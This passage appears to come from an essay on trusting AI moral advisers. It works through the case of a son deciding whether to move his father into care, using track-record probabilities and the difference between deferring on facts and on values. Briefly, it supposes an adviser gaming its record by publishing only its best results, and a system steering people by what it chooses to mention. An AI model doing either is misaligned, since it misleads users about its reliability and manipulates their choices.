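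A careless adviser can also get a good record by copying market prices, answering easy questions or publishing only its best results, whereas hardly anyone fakes a bad record. Suppose these tricks raise a careless adviser's chance of a good record from 20% to 50%, while a careful adviser's chance stays at 80%. A good record then raises P(M) from 0.60 to only 0.62, while a bad one lowers it to 0.56, about twice as large a change.

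Some bad records should count for little. If every forecaster does badly on a subject, one adviser's poor score may only show that the subject is unpredictable. A bad record of predicting falls is also irrelevant to a verdict that depends on the father's right to refuse. And a false factual premise removes one argument for moving him, but someone else may have a better one.

### Matching the record to the premise

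The model is based on the assumption that the record raises P(F) for the premise that decides this case. That holds only if the adviser earned the record on similar premises. Suppose an adviser is right about its own subject 90% of the time, and there is a 50% chance that its skill carries over to falls. If the skill doesn't carry over, the adviser is right half the time. P(F) is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7, and the verdict has a 0.59 chance of being right instead of 0.68. If there is only a 25% chance that the skill carries over, the verdict's chance of being right falls to 0.55, barely above the 0.51 it had without any record.

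A good record on one premise may not justify trust in another about the same subject. A forecaster may be good at predicting how many people will fall next year without knowing whether moving to a care home prevents falls, because predicting an event is different from predicting the effect of an action. Differences in the time span, the size of the risk and whether the premise concerns one person or a group can matter just as much.

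| Premise | Record that supports it well | Record that supports it poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Moving will make a fall less likely | Forecasts of trials that compared care at home with care elsewhere | Forecasts of the number of falls nationally |
| He will be content there in a year | Forecasts about individual residents, checked after a year | Forecasts of average satisfaction next month |
| The chance of a fatal accident at home is below 1 in 1,000 | Thousands of forecasts about rare accidents | Forecasts of elections and oil prices |
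| Most of his relatives will approve | Forecasts of how many relatives approved of similar moves | Forecasts of which of two letters persuades more people |

AI systems have their strongest track records on public events and on effects in well-described trials, but those records support only some of the premises in everyday advice.

No row in the table, including the one about approval, supports the claim that the father's safety matters more than his wishes.

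### Deferring on the facts and keeping the weights open

The son can reasonably defer to the system on how likely his father is to fall, if it has the right kind of record. He has much less reason to defer to it on how that risk compares with the loss of his father's home. The system can help him separate these questions by giving its forecast and explaining how the relative weight given to the risk and the home would have to change for its advice to change.

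Suppose the system predicts that moving will cut the father's chance of a serious fall in the next year from 40% to 15%. If he moves, he is certain to lose his home. If these are the only two things that matter, he should move only if losing his home is less than a quarter as bad as a serious fall. The son may never have compared the two this way, but he can discuss the comparison with his father, who may think losing the house is worse than a fall. They don't need to know how the system weighs the two harms.

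Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, distinguish two ways of learning from an adviser. A person can tell a friend that it is raining, or point out of the window so that she sees for herself. Her belief depends on the speaker's reliability only in the first case. Landes and colleagues want AI moral advisers to work in the second way, by asking questions and drawing attention to ideas. They worry that people who only follow instructions will lose their moral skills, as drivers who always use satellite navigation can lose their sense of direction.

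Their main concern is whether AI advisers make users better people, not whether each decision is correct. But the distinction also helps with the uncertainty about M. The son can't check the system's forecast of falls by thinking about it, so he needs a track record of its forecasts. But if the system points out that his father has lived on the same street for fifty years and knows everyone there, he can see for himself why that matters, even if the system's own values are poor.

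AI systems may be quite good at this. In Zhu and Lazar's study, across 11 models, the models' criteria contained 5,748 unique considerations and the human criteria 2,542. The cases had been chosen to favour the human side. Some of the extra considerations may be padding, and a system can still steer people by choosing what to mention, so the son should also ask what someone opposed to the move would say.

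Leaving people to decide how much weight each consideration gets has a drawback, because their weights can be worse than the system's. The son may want his father in a care home mainly so that he can stop worrying about him, and he would benefit if the system's response pointed this out. The response could include a question about whether he would accept the same trade between safety and independence for himself at his father's age. If the question changes his mind, he has a reason he can explain to his father, and it doesn't depend on how well the system forecasts falls.
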